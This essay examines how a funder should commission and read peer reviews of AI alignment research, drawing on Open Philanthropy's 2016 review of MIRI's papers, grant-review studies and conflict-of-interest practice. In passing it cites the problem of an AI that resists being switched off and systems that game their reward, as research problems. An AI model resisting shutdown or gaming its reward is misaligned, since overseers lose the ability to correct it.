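No question on either form was about how the papers fitted together. External reviewers of the paper on delayed answers got a link to a MIRI blog post that presented that paper and *Inductive Coherence* as two halves of one problem, but the published forms for *Inductive Coherence* have no such link. An adviser who found the post anyway wrote that the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas was perhaps more interesting than the paper, and could imagine becoming more excited about it.

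Some purposes were also hard to find in any paper. With the HOL paper, MIRI hoped to push the people who write verification software towards tools that could check systems that change themselves. A reader of the paper might assume instead that MIRI wanted to build AI out of theorem provers, which Soares said was "in no way the goal". To judge whether MIRI's plan was likely to work, a reviewer would need to know about the verification software community and Kumar's position in it as a major contributor to HOL.

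One adviser added a note to a review after learning from the other reviewers about another way logical uncertainty might help AI systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. The adviser still had reservations, but they now concerned a better version of the argument.

Judging the programme instead of the papers is risky because any weak paper can be presented as a step towards something greater. MIRI's claim about the pair deserves some credit because MIRI made it before the reviews, both on its blog and in the email to Beckstead, and because logical induction did come out of that work. If MIRI had discovered the connection only after reading the reviews, a funder would have had good reason to ignore the claim. Funders can reduce the risk by having the grantee explain how its papers are connected before anyone reviews them, and then asking reviewers whether the explanation is true.

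### "How hard would it be for someone else?"

Open Philanthropy gave examples of how reviewers might answer the question about difficulty. A reviewer might say that a graduate student could make comparable progress in about a month, or that only a few people in the field could do so in six months. The external reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year.

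The two external reviewers of the paper on delayed answers were less impressed. One thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, though a correct write-up might take a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. For *Inductive Coherence*, one reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge.

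These answers are hard to compare. "About 20 people" partly reflects which topics are fashionable, because the reviewer added that universities could train a few more such people every year but mostly steer students towards other topics. One estimate for the paper on delayed answers is several times the other, but they are for different people, and only one includes the time it takes to get the proof right. The question was still informative, because Soares agreed that the algorithm was easy to come up with but thought the result less trivial than the first reviewer had suggested.

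A result can also be both easy and new. That paper includes a proof that when delays can grow without limit, no method of prediction is guaranteed to keep up with the best of a set of experts. The first reviewer gave a short argument for this. Suppose the answer to question n arrives e^n steps late. By step T the forecaster has seen only about log T answers, which is 13 after a million steps and too few to tell which expert to trust. The reviewer called the result trivial but said it had not appeared in the literature before.

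Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how quickly someone could make progress "if working on these questions", so they had no reason to count the effort of coming up with the questions. Soares said that MIRI deliberately looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that are not very hard but that no established field would think to work on. If so, Open Philanthropy needed to know whether anyone else would have done the work, but it had asked whether they could.

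Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had a more radical objection, which MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy before the reviews began. He expected that any technique good enough to use in a safe AI would have a very simple core that might take three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's current solution looked hard, he took that as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

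Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People joke that the person holding an AI's off switch might be in danger. It takes some thought to get from that joke to the open technical problem of how to build a system that does not care whether anyone uses the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution that failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress, because anyone who has seen the proposal knows there is a problem to solve before building the system.

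Mathematicians also know that a result's difficulty may not match its value. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks one theorem as the second best of a career in mathematics and calls it "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminary ideas are in place.

Yudkowsky was probably right that difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness, and he made the point too early for it to be an excuse for bad reviews. But most easy results are not the simple core of a useful theory. If an easy proof may be a breakthrough and a hard one may be a sign of confusion, a funder can't count either against MIRI. Yudkowsky compared the simple idea of a causal model with the difficult theorems Judea Pearl proved about such models. Those theorems are much of the reason to believe the idea was good, and a reviewer reading three paragraphs about a new idea has no such theorems yet. The reviewer can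 at least say what people in the field can now do or ask that they could not before.

### Difficulty when AI can write the proof

In 2016 a hard proof was at least good evidence that someone at the organisation was a capable mathematician who understood the problem, but ten years later it is much weaker evidence. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 712 papers of AI-generated mathematics. The Symposium on the Theory of Computing is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field in which some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had expertise. Its 2027 programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

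STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665, despite a new limit of five papers per author. The committee also made submissions public, with authors' names, and allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it.

The new rule that matters most to a funder requires an author of every paper to explain it in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author should cover why the problem matters, the main ideas behind the proofs, and the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a long-running blog about the field, welcomes the check on understanding but warns that the videos may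 hurt non-native English speakers. A funder has far fewer grantees than STOC has authors, so a technical adviser can talk to them instead and ask follow-up questions.

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student verifying every step of a difficult proof. Fortnow's supervisor then asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. AI widens this gap for authors, who can now have a correct proof without having gone through the steps.

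Universities have the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. The mathematician Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit a person only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, which is mostly the choice of problem, the decisive observation and the new concepts.

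Guo's rule makes sense for a funder deciding whether to pay someone's salary, but it is the wrong rule for deciding whether a result is useful, since a theorem that makes AI safer does so whoever or whatever proved it. The rule also makes the old question about difficulty easier to answer. A funder can give a current model the problem without the solution and see how far it gets, instead of asking a professor to imagine a graduate student attempting the problem. This works best before the result is public, because otherwise the model may have seen it.

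### A checklist for the review brief

- Write down the decision that the reviews are for, and choose the work to fit it. Recent papers by new staff help to decide whether to pay for more staff. To decide whether a programme is worth funding at all, reviewers need its best work of any date.
- Let the grantee nominate the work and say which pieces belong together. Settle any disagreement about the list before sending anything out.
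- Attach a page by the grantee on what each result is for and what it is not for. If nobody is claiming to have a practical algorithm, say so.
- If the most important result is confidential, find an outside reviewer whom the grantee will trust with it, or postpone the decision.
- Ask outside specialists about correctness, novelty and the stated scientific problem. Ask advisers whether the safety problem is real, and then, separately, how much the work would help if it were.
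- Have every adviser describe a future in which the work turns out to be useless.
- Split the question about difficulty. How long would the proof take a trained person, how far does a current AI model get with it, and was anyone else likely to ask the question?
- Have someone talk to the researchers about the main ideas and about what they used AI for.
- Give reviewers a way to say "I can't judge this", and treat it as different from a low score.

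## Finding reviewers and handling their conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy wanted reviewers who understood MIRI's work and had no stake in the verdict. Few people in such a small field met both criteria, so in 2016 it used a panel of advisers who already knew the alignment world and academics from established areas of computer science.

### The 2016 panel

Open Philanthropy named its four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four were machine learning researchers with an interest in safety, and Olah and Amodei later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names Open Philanthropy kept private. The work was divided like this:

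| Result | Adviser reviews | External reviews | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The paper on delayed answers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 1, plus one by Dewey | 0 | 0 |

The external reviews add up to seven, from eight people, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference.

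The HOL paper had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding someone with the right background. It needed a second opinion more than the other papers did, since both advisers who read it wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. Open Philanthropy singled out only this paper as technically impressive, but that verdict depended mainly on one academic, and nobody else on the panel was in a position to notice if that person had misjudged it.

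The four advisers were not fully independent of one another in judging relevance. In June 2016 all four, with two others, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda about accidents in machine learning systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning earlier philosophical worries about AI into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. The four presumably thought that work on machine learning was a good route to safety. They may have been right, but asking a third and fourth of them whether MIRI's very different route was relevant would add less than asking someone who had started from other assumptions. They did not all agree, though, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

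### How twenty people become three

The external reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. If half of them are too closely connected to the authors, as collaborators, colleagues or competitors, the funder can ask about ten people. If a third of those agree, the funder has about three reviewers.

Three is only an average. If each person decides independently, the funder can work out how likely it is to end up without even two reviewers, and how much that depends on the strictness of its rule about conflicts:

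| Share of the 20 excluded | People left to ask | Expected to accept | Chance of getting fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15 | 5 | 2% |
| Half | 10 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Three quarters | 5 | 1.7 | 46% |

A rule that would be harmless in cancer research can therefore leave a funder of agent foundations without a panel.

The assumption that a third will accept is a guess, and acceptance rates vary widely. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had strong support from a medical school when they invited 180 of its researchers to score grant proposals, and 142 agreed. At that rate, eight of the ten people would accept. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people who work on AI and got 111 responses. At that rate, only one of the ten would accept. A paid, personal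 request from a funder should do better than a mass email, but reading a hard paper takes much longer than filling in a survey.

The people who refuse may also hold different views from the people who accept. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to answer a survey on AI's future. He declined after reading the questions because many of them seemed to assume that AI threatens humanity's existence. A safety funder that mentions extinction in its first email may lose sceptics in the same way, and then mistake the sympathy of the remaining reviewers for expert opinion. Open Philanthropy probably reduced this problem by asking academics about reasoning and mathematics, which did not require them to accept a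 view about AI risk.

The figure of 20 applies to only one unusual MIRI paper. An external reviewer of the paper on delayed answers listed nine earlier papers about learning from delayed feedback and said that all their authors, and many other people, could work on such questions. It makes sense to estimate the pool of possible reviewers separately for each paper, and to be strict about conflicts of interest when the pool is large.

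### Whether closer experts judge better

A funder that relaxes its conflict-of-interest rules gets reviewers who know more about the work. Research on medical grants gives some idea of how these reviewers behave.

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people who had published on the disease, people who hadn't but had a coauthor who had, and people with no link to it. Each reviewer scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. The researchers used the standard subject keywords of medical papers to measure how far each reviewer's work was from each proposal.

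Reviewers who were closer to a proposal gave it lower scores, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant reviewers (0.86 in the strictest version of the analysis and 1.10 in a looser one). If the school had used only the closest experts, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places in the ranking.

In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave steadily lower scores the closer a proposal was to their own work. The researchers think this is because experts notice more about a proposal, and much of what they notice is flaws. If reviewers were instead marking down their competitors, the penalty should have jumped for work very close to their own. The experiment didn't measure which proposals were actually good, so it doesn't prove that the harsher scores were more accurate.

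Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that no earlier medical paper had combined. The study can't rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to an idea. But if reviewers were misjudging them, hiring more reviewers would not help, because they would all tend to make the same mistake.

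Those reviewers did not know whose proposals they were scoring, which is unrealistic in a field where people recognise each other's ideas. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 1,450 ordinary reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which the applicant's name was visible. The 1,044 reviewers had also rated their own expertise. Again the more expert reviewers were harsher, with a difference of 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of expertise in the data. Most of the variation in scores had other causes.

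Scores depended less on expertise when either the reviewer or the applicant was senior. Gallo and colleagues suspect that reviewers sometimes forgive weaknesses in an application because they know the applicant's record. Their data cannot show whether this is a sensible use of information or favouritism.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li found a way to separate reviewers' expertise from their bias, using records of almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Citations are also a sign of good work, so a simple comparison would not show whether related reviewers were showing favouritism.

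Li got around this by using the NIH's committees, which have "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who are about as well qualified but have less influence. Suppose two applicants come before the same meeting, and each has been cited by three of the reviewers. Two of the three who cited the first applicant are permanent members, but only one of the three who cited the second is. Since the number of citing reviewers is the same, Li could treat the extra permanent member as extra influence and not as evidence of a better applicant.

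Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the application's quality. That figure combines two effects, because a related reviewer may favour work like their own and may also be better at judging its quality. To separate the two, Li measured the quality of both funded and rejected applications by matching them to the resulting papers and counting citations. This was possible because NIH applicants often apply with nearly finished research and publish it whether or not they get the grant. Related reviewers were biased in favour of applicants in their own area, but were also better at telling which of their applications were strong.

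Li estimated that treating related applicants as though they were unrelated would lower the quality of the research the NIH funds by two to three per cent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. This comparison leaves out the research of people who were discouraged from entering the field. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li pointed out that a field that looks like a club may put off students who would have been good at it.

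### What carries over to a field this small

Closer reviewers were harsher in Boudreau's and Gallo's studies and kinder in Li's, but the studies measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau's and Gallo's teams measured how well a reviewer knew the subject, while Li measured whether the reviewer had cited the applicant. Li also studied the decisions of whole committees after discussion, whereas the other two studied individual scores. One explanation that fits all three results is that knowing the subject makes reviewers strict and knowing the applicant makes them lenient, but nobody has tested this directly.

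If it is right, a funder of agent foundations cannot predict which way a close reviewer will lean, because nearly everyone who knows the subject also knows the people. Christiano, for example, had worked on related problems and written papers with MIRI, and he was more favourable than the other advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but it might equally have come from having worked with MIRI on it. One person's opinion cannot show which explanation is correct, and Li needed a great many applications to separate the two effects.

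Expertise probably benefits reviews of alignment research too, because the 2016 reviews contain a clear example. One external reviewer of the paper on delayed answers wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody else had considered delays that grow without limit. The other pointed to a 2013 theorem that already covered many such delays, and said MIRI had described that work incorrectly. Both had enough background for a funder to hire them, but only the second knew this part of the literature well. A funder that had hired only the first would have thought the setting newer than it was.

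Boudreau and colleagues argue that in medicine, distant reviewers cannot see what experts see, and it is unclear whether adding up many of their opinions helps. For a funder of alignment research, three reviewers who know the area may be more useful than 30 who know only neighbouring ones.

I would not carry over Li's figure of two to three per cent, though, if "I" were a funder deciding whom to exclude.

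The NIH runs about 180 standing committees, each with dozens of members, so it can usually replace an excluded expert with somebody who knows almost as much. A replacement reviewer for the HOL paper might come from another discipline, so the panel would lose more knowledge. The bias could also be greater, because a single grant can change who has a job in a field of 20 people. Li measured quality by citations and publications, not by safety. The NIH evidence supports keeping some connected experts on a panel, but a safety funder can't use it to decide how many.

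### How insular the field is

A funder could avoid the close-knit alignment community by relying on ordinary AI researchers, but many of them do not know alignment's basic ideas. In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics among them, had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Soares and Fallenstein's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. A third of respondents knew no more than the name of the alignment problem itself.

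The safety researchers in the survey, in turn, knew some machine learning concepts less well than the other groups did, especially the more advanced ones. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came through one fellowship in Cambridge, so this is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

Field also found that the people who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried about AI. This may mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who aren't worried don't bother to read them, so a funder should not assume that a sceptical reviewer would change their mind after reading them. Someone who doesn't know the field's terms can still be a good reviewer. Instrumental convergence takes a paragraph to explain, and an academic who has never heard of it can still find a mistake in a proof.

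Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers in the two fields from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They use "ethics" for work on present harms such as biased algorithms, and "safety" for work on problems such as loss of control. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields.

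This result concerns the gap between safety and ethics, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers are closed off from the rest of computer science, which matters more to a funder of agent foundations. The study included only papers from established conferences and left out those that had appeared only as preprints, so everyone in it had at least some contact with mainstream research. By the study's classification, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both camps, so the line between the camps is not very sharp.

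The finding about bridges is still useful for choosing reviewers. If only a few people work on both sides of a divide, they are the ones who can explain each side to the other. They also tend to have collaborators on both sides, so a rule against reviewers who have recently co-authored with an applicant is likely to exclude them first.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how the AI safety community's social and financial ties developed together. Members of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute talked on the same mailing lists for more than a decade before the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, published a well-known book on superintelligence that drew heavily on their ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and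 Schiff also report criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". A funder who wants two independent opinions could easily hire two reviewers who learned the subject from the same essays.

### Which conflicts matter

Co-authorship is the easiest conflict to find, because anyone can look up who has written papers together. Open Philanthropy avoided it by preferring newer papers to ones that MIRI might have written with Christiano, one of the four advisers. But each paper needed only two advisers to review it, so Open Philanthropy could have accepted older work and sent any paper by Christiano to two of the other three. When Open Philanthropy's staff and the advisers met for a day to discuss the reviews, he could have left the room while they discussed his paper.

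Past employment is harder to deal with, because former colleagues often know things that were never published. MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, so some of the people best able to explain that research are former employees. They may be loyal to MIRI or resent it. A funder can ask them what the researchers tried and why they gave up on it, and ask someone else whether the work deserves money.

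Conflicts of interest are hard to judge when a reviewer has a rival research agenda, because reviewers often sincerely prefer their own approach. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* disclosed that they were working on a neighbouring topic, how to make good decisions with limited computing power. They found MIRI's direction less interesting. This could be bias, or they may have chosen their topic because they had considered the alternatives and found them less promising. The disclosure lets readers consider both possibilities.

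In an anonymous review of the paper on delayed answers, an adviser was asked about better approaches and listed several papers, including work by Christiano and Steinhardt, warning that the list was a very biased sample. Christiano and Steinhardt were both on the panel. The suggestions may have been good, but a reader cannot tell whether the adviser was recommending their own work, a fellow adviser's or both.

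Publication lists don't show friendships, which may be the most common conflict of interest in this field. The "buddy system" accusation against Open Philanthropy was about friendship too. The only practical way to find out is to ask reviewers. "Would you find it hard to see this person after recommending against them?" is a better question than whether they are friends, since people in a small community may be friendly with everyone.

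Reviewers can have a financial conflict of interest even if they have never met the grantee. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a community researcher who reviews for that funder may also depend on it for a salary, or hope to. That gives the reviewer a reason to say what the funder seems to want to hear. The reviewer may also be competing with the grantee for the same budget. Academics outside the field are less exposed to these conflicts, but they still have some. The reviewer of the HOL paper recommended supporting follow-up work, and almost anyone qualified to review that paper would belong to a specialty that stood to benefit. This doesn't justify dismissing the recommendation, but given Li's results, a second opinion would be useful.

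The grantee can also influence the outcome. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before it was published. The published version still said that MIRI had made limited progress and that some of its staff had behaved unprofessionally, so MIRI evidently did not get all the criticism removed, but outsiders can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher. Open Philanthropy also had a reason to stay on good terms with MIRI, because it expected to ask for much more of MIRI's time in future.

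### What each remedy costs

Recusal, which means keeping a conflicted person out of a decision, loses more knowledge than any other remedy. It is easy to justify when the reviewer wrote the paper or would be paid from the grant. For weaker connections, a funder can still use the person's knowledge without giving them a vote. For example, a former collaborator could read the other reviewers' drafts and point out factual errors, without giving a rating or joining the final discussion. The collaborator could still tilt the result by choosing which errors to point out, but the other reviewers can check each correction.

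Disclosure takes almost no effort, and the funder can ask for it before sending anyone a paper. Gallo and colleagues describe how the American Institute of Biological Sciences did this when it organised the reviews in their study. It sent each potential reviewer the title, the abstract and the applicant's name. People who accepted supplied a CV and signed a conflict-of-interest form, and the institute's staff looked for further conflicts before sending the full application. A CV will show a former employer that a reviewer forgot to mention, but not personal ties such as sharing a flat with the applicant.

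The institute's scale for self-rated expertise would also have been useful in 2016. The top rating was for an application in the reviewer's "specific area of active research", and the bottom one was for a subject the reviewer knew only from general reading. A safety funder could ask reviewers to rate their expertise twice, once on the mathematics and once on the argument that it matters to AI safety. The advisers on the HOL paper said unprompted that they could not judge its technical merit, but a funder should not rely on reviewers to volunteer this.

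Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves open how far to discount the review. If a reviewer discloses work on a rival approach, a funder might ignore a valid objection or accept a biased one. It helps to get a second reviewer with opposing interests. If a former collaborator and a competitor both say that a proof is wrong, their conflicts hardly matter.

Anonymity protects reviewers who might otherwise have to criticise a future colleague in public, but it prevents outsiders from looking for conflicts of interest or later checking a particular reviewer's record. Open Philanthropy published what its academics wrote and withheld their names. The NIH does almost the opposite, keeping scores secret while usually letting applicants know who a committee's permanent members are. Open Philanthropy's approach is probably better for a disputed research programme, because readers can test an argument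 without knowing who made it, but would learn very little from a list of names about why the panel was unimpressed.

Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small field. Open Philanthropy had already named its four advisers, so each anonymous adviser review had only a few possible authors. Open Philanthropy could have attached a short statement to every review, such as "has never worked with the authors and works on a competing approach". With a pool of 20 people, though, two or three such details might identify the reviewer. The funder can keep the full statement private and publish a vaguer one, as long as it asks the reviewer first.

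Hiding the grantee's name from reviewers would help even less. A specialist would often recognise MIRI's work from the problem it addressed. Hiding names also does not stop reviewers from being harsher on familiar topics and very novel ideas, since the reviewers in Boudreau's experiment did this without knowing any names.

Publishing reviews exposes weak reasoning by reviewers as well as by grantees. Outsiders can argue about the 2016 panel only because Open Philanthropy published some of its reviews. But some people will not write frankly, or will not take part, if they expect their reviews to be public. Only three of Open Philanthropy's four advisers allowed it to publish anonymous versions of their reviews, so the public has just one of the two adviser reviews for *Inductive Coherence*, and one of the two for the paper on delayed answers. Reviews of unpublished work also stayed private,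 including those of *Optimal Predictors*, which Open Philanthropy says were very mixed. The missing reviews might make MIRI look better or worse, so readers cannot assume that the published ones are a fair sample of the panel's opinions.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*

 describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other reviewers' scores. The evaluators in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. A panel that confers too early may therefore talk itself into being negative. Conferring can also add knowledge, as it did for the adviser who added a note on logical uncertainty after talking to the other reviewers. The adviser labelled the note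 as an update and left the original answer in place, so a reader can see both. Other panels could copy this easily: everyone submits a written review before the discussion, and any later change goes underneath it with a reason.

For the HOL paper, a funder might ask all 20 people about their connections before excluding anyone. If three are willing and one of them used to work with an author, the funder could have the other two write independent reviews and ask the former colleague to check both reviews for factual mistakes. If only the former colleague and a competitor are willing, the funder should probably hire both, tell readers about the connections and give particular attention to anything they agree on. Replacing them with two strangers who have no conflicts but cannot follow the proofs would be worse.

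## Reading reviews that disagree

The 2016 reviews of MIRI's work contradict one another less than they seem to. The sharpest contrasts are between an external reviewer's opinion of the mathematics and a technical adviser's opinion of its use for AI safety, and both opinions could be right. The deeper disagreement was between the advisers and MIRI, and Soares's replies to the advisers' objections did not resolve it.

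### *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*

Reviewers disagreed most about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. For a system to survive n upgrades, their method has to assume that n "inaccessible cardinals" (extraordinarily large infinite sets) exist. The key result is that if a statement can be proved inside the system's model of its own logic by assuming n of these sets, the statement is true, provided that n + 1 exist. This is why each upgrade uses up one level of trust.

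In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the external reviewer called the paper "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves. Specialists already knew that some kind of layering was necessary, and others had used inaccessible cardinals for it. The new parts were the connection to programs that update themselves and the first working software for building a tower of such layers to any height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer also thought the paper was exceptionally well written.

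The same reviewer pointed out two gaps, one of which a non-expert could easily miss. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a program that updates itself. They also did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside the logic, which such a program would need before it could accept a new version. Soares agreed. Kumar was already leading a follow-up project, but it was going slowly because HOL needed more development first.

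Both advisers doubted the obstacle was real. One expected a system reasoning with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, without proving anything about itself. This adviser still thought anyone who found the question easy to settle had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. The same adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, judging its assumptions somewhat less plausible than usual but the case for its relevance stronger than usual if they held.

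The other adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual. Even if AI systems did reason by proving theorems, this adviser saw easier ways around Gödel's obstacle. An agent could keep adding enough axioms for any finite number of successors, or upgrade its parts separately while preserving some fairly weak guarantees.

Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found it did not help. He accepted that a finite number of levels works in a sense, but thought it treated a symptom. MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning fail when they have to describe themselves. Going by the external reviewer's description, adding axioms is close to what Fallenstein and Kumar had done, so the adviser may have been proposing the paper's own method as an alternative to it.

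The advisers' main point was that real systems will rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that a rule of thumb is an approximation, and if the thing it approximates wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. This argument is fair but not decisive. Soares also remarked that people more or less manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time, even without a theory.

### *Inductive Coherence*

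The algorithm in this paper takes a mathematical statement and a number n, and returns a probability that converges as n grows. One external reviewer thought the paper was clear and the theorems seemed correct, but did not see why anyone should want the algorithm to have these properties. For example, one property concerns infinite sequences of statements in which each implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason for a real decision maker to care about them.

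The reviewer also objected that someone who has to act early cannot tell how close the current probability is to its final value, and suspected that no algorithm could tell them. The reviewer found it unclear whether the final probability would mean anything useful for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, and saw no obvious way to include what a person already believes.

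Soares does not address these points in his published comments. He answered the complaint about doubly exponential running time, but the other objections would apply equally to a fast algorithm. This reviewer also said that MIRI's authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", which prompted Soares's comment about low-hanging fruit on strange branches.

The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but considered the paper's importance largely subjective. This reviewer wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that the paper should have had one, and supplied it. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction, which some earlier methods treat as independent of one another. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that 100 of them are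 all true is 37 per cent, and the chance that infinitely many are all true is zero. A reasoner that gives the axioms of arithmetic a probability of zero cannot use them to reason about numbers.

The only adviser whose review was published raised a different problem. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it accounts for its uncertainty. But a system that meets MIRI's requirement could assign certainty to something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably in the time it has. As an example of better research, the adviser described recent work on Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good its options are, and researchers had developed a version that fixes this.

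Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He guessed that his underlying disagreement with the adviser was about whether a research programme could change how people build AI as much as the shift from hand-written rules to deep learning did, and whether such a change was needed. The adviser rated the result between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but warned that they might well have misjudged it.

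The reviewers directly contradicted each other on only one small matter, the quality of the writing. The adviser found the paper significantly better written than the average conference submission, while the second external reviewer thought it could be clearer and that the abstract should state the main result.

### *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*

This paper got the worst technical reviews. It considers a forecaster who can listen to many experts but learns the right answers only after ever longer delays. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe an algorithm called EvOp. Their main theorem shows that if one expert always makes the best possible prediction from the available information, EvOp eventually performs as well as that expert.

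One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the theorem depends on. One gap involves a bound on the chance that a running total reaches some number. The bound holds for a number fixed in advance, but the proof applied it to a random number. For example, if the random number were the running total itself, the total would be certain to reach it, even if the bound implied this was unlikely. The reviewer suggested a remedy and suspected that the whole proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

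Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted an erratum clarifying two of the other gaps, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares did not mention the random number in his reply. The other external reviewer did not identify the same errors but also complained of hand-waving and found an ambiguous definition, so two specialists independently distrusted the paper's rigour.

Both reviewers thought the main idea was easy. The shorter of their two estimates, a day or two for a graduate student, looks optimistic for a complete proof, since three authors had published a proof with gaps.

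The adviser's reading notes, which Open Philanthropy published with the review, also suggest some difficulty. In a first attempt, made late at night after reading the abstract, the adviser sketched a simple strategy in which the forecaster waits for the first answer, learns from it, then waits for the second, and so on. The adviser later realised that some answers never arrive, so the forecaster could wait forever.

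The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why MIRI had not used the standard method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. It averages the experts' predictions, giving each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as that expert's errors add up. Soares replied that the method fails in an example from the paper.

In a simplified version of that example, someone tosses a fair coin once for each long run of questions and uses the result as the answer to every question in the run, but reveals the answers only when the run is over. Each run is much longer than all the earlier runs combined. One expert always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and a third always gives heads a 50 per cent chance, which is the best anyone can do before seeing a run's answers.

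Suppose the first 111 answers were all tails and the next run was 1,000 heads. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expert who always says heads has lost 111 points, and the expert who always says 50 per cent has lost 1,111 × 0.25, or about 278. The standard method therefore starts the next run almost certain of heads, although the next coin is as likely to come up tails as heads. Soares added that the natural fix, giving old evidence less weight, does not work either.

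This is his strongest reply because anyone can check it. The reviewer knew enough to find errors in the proof but missed the point of one of the paper's examples, which the adviser's notes describe correctly. The reviewer had also complained that the paper was badly explained, so MIRI may be partly to blame.

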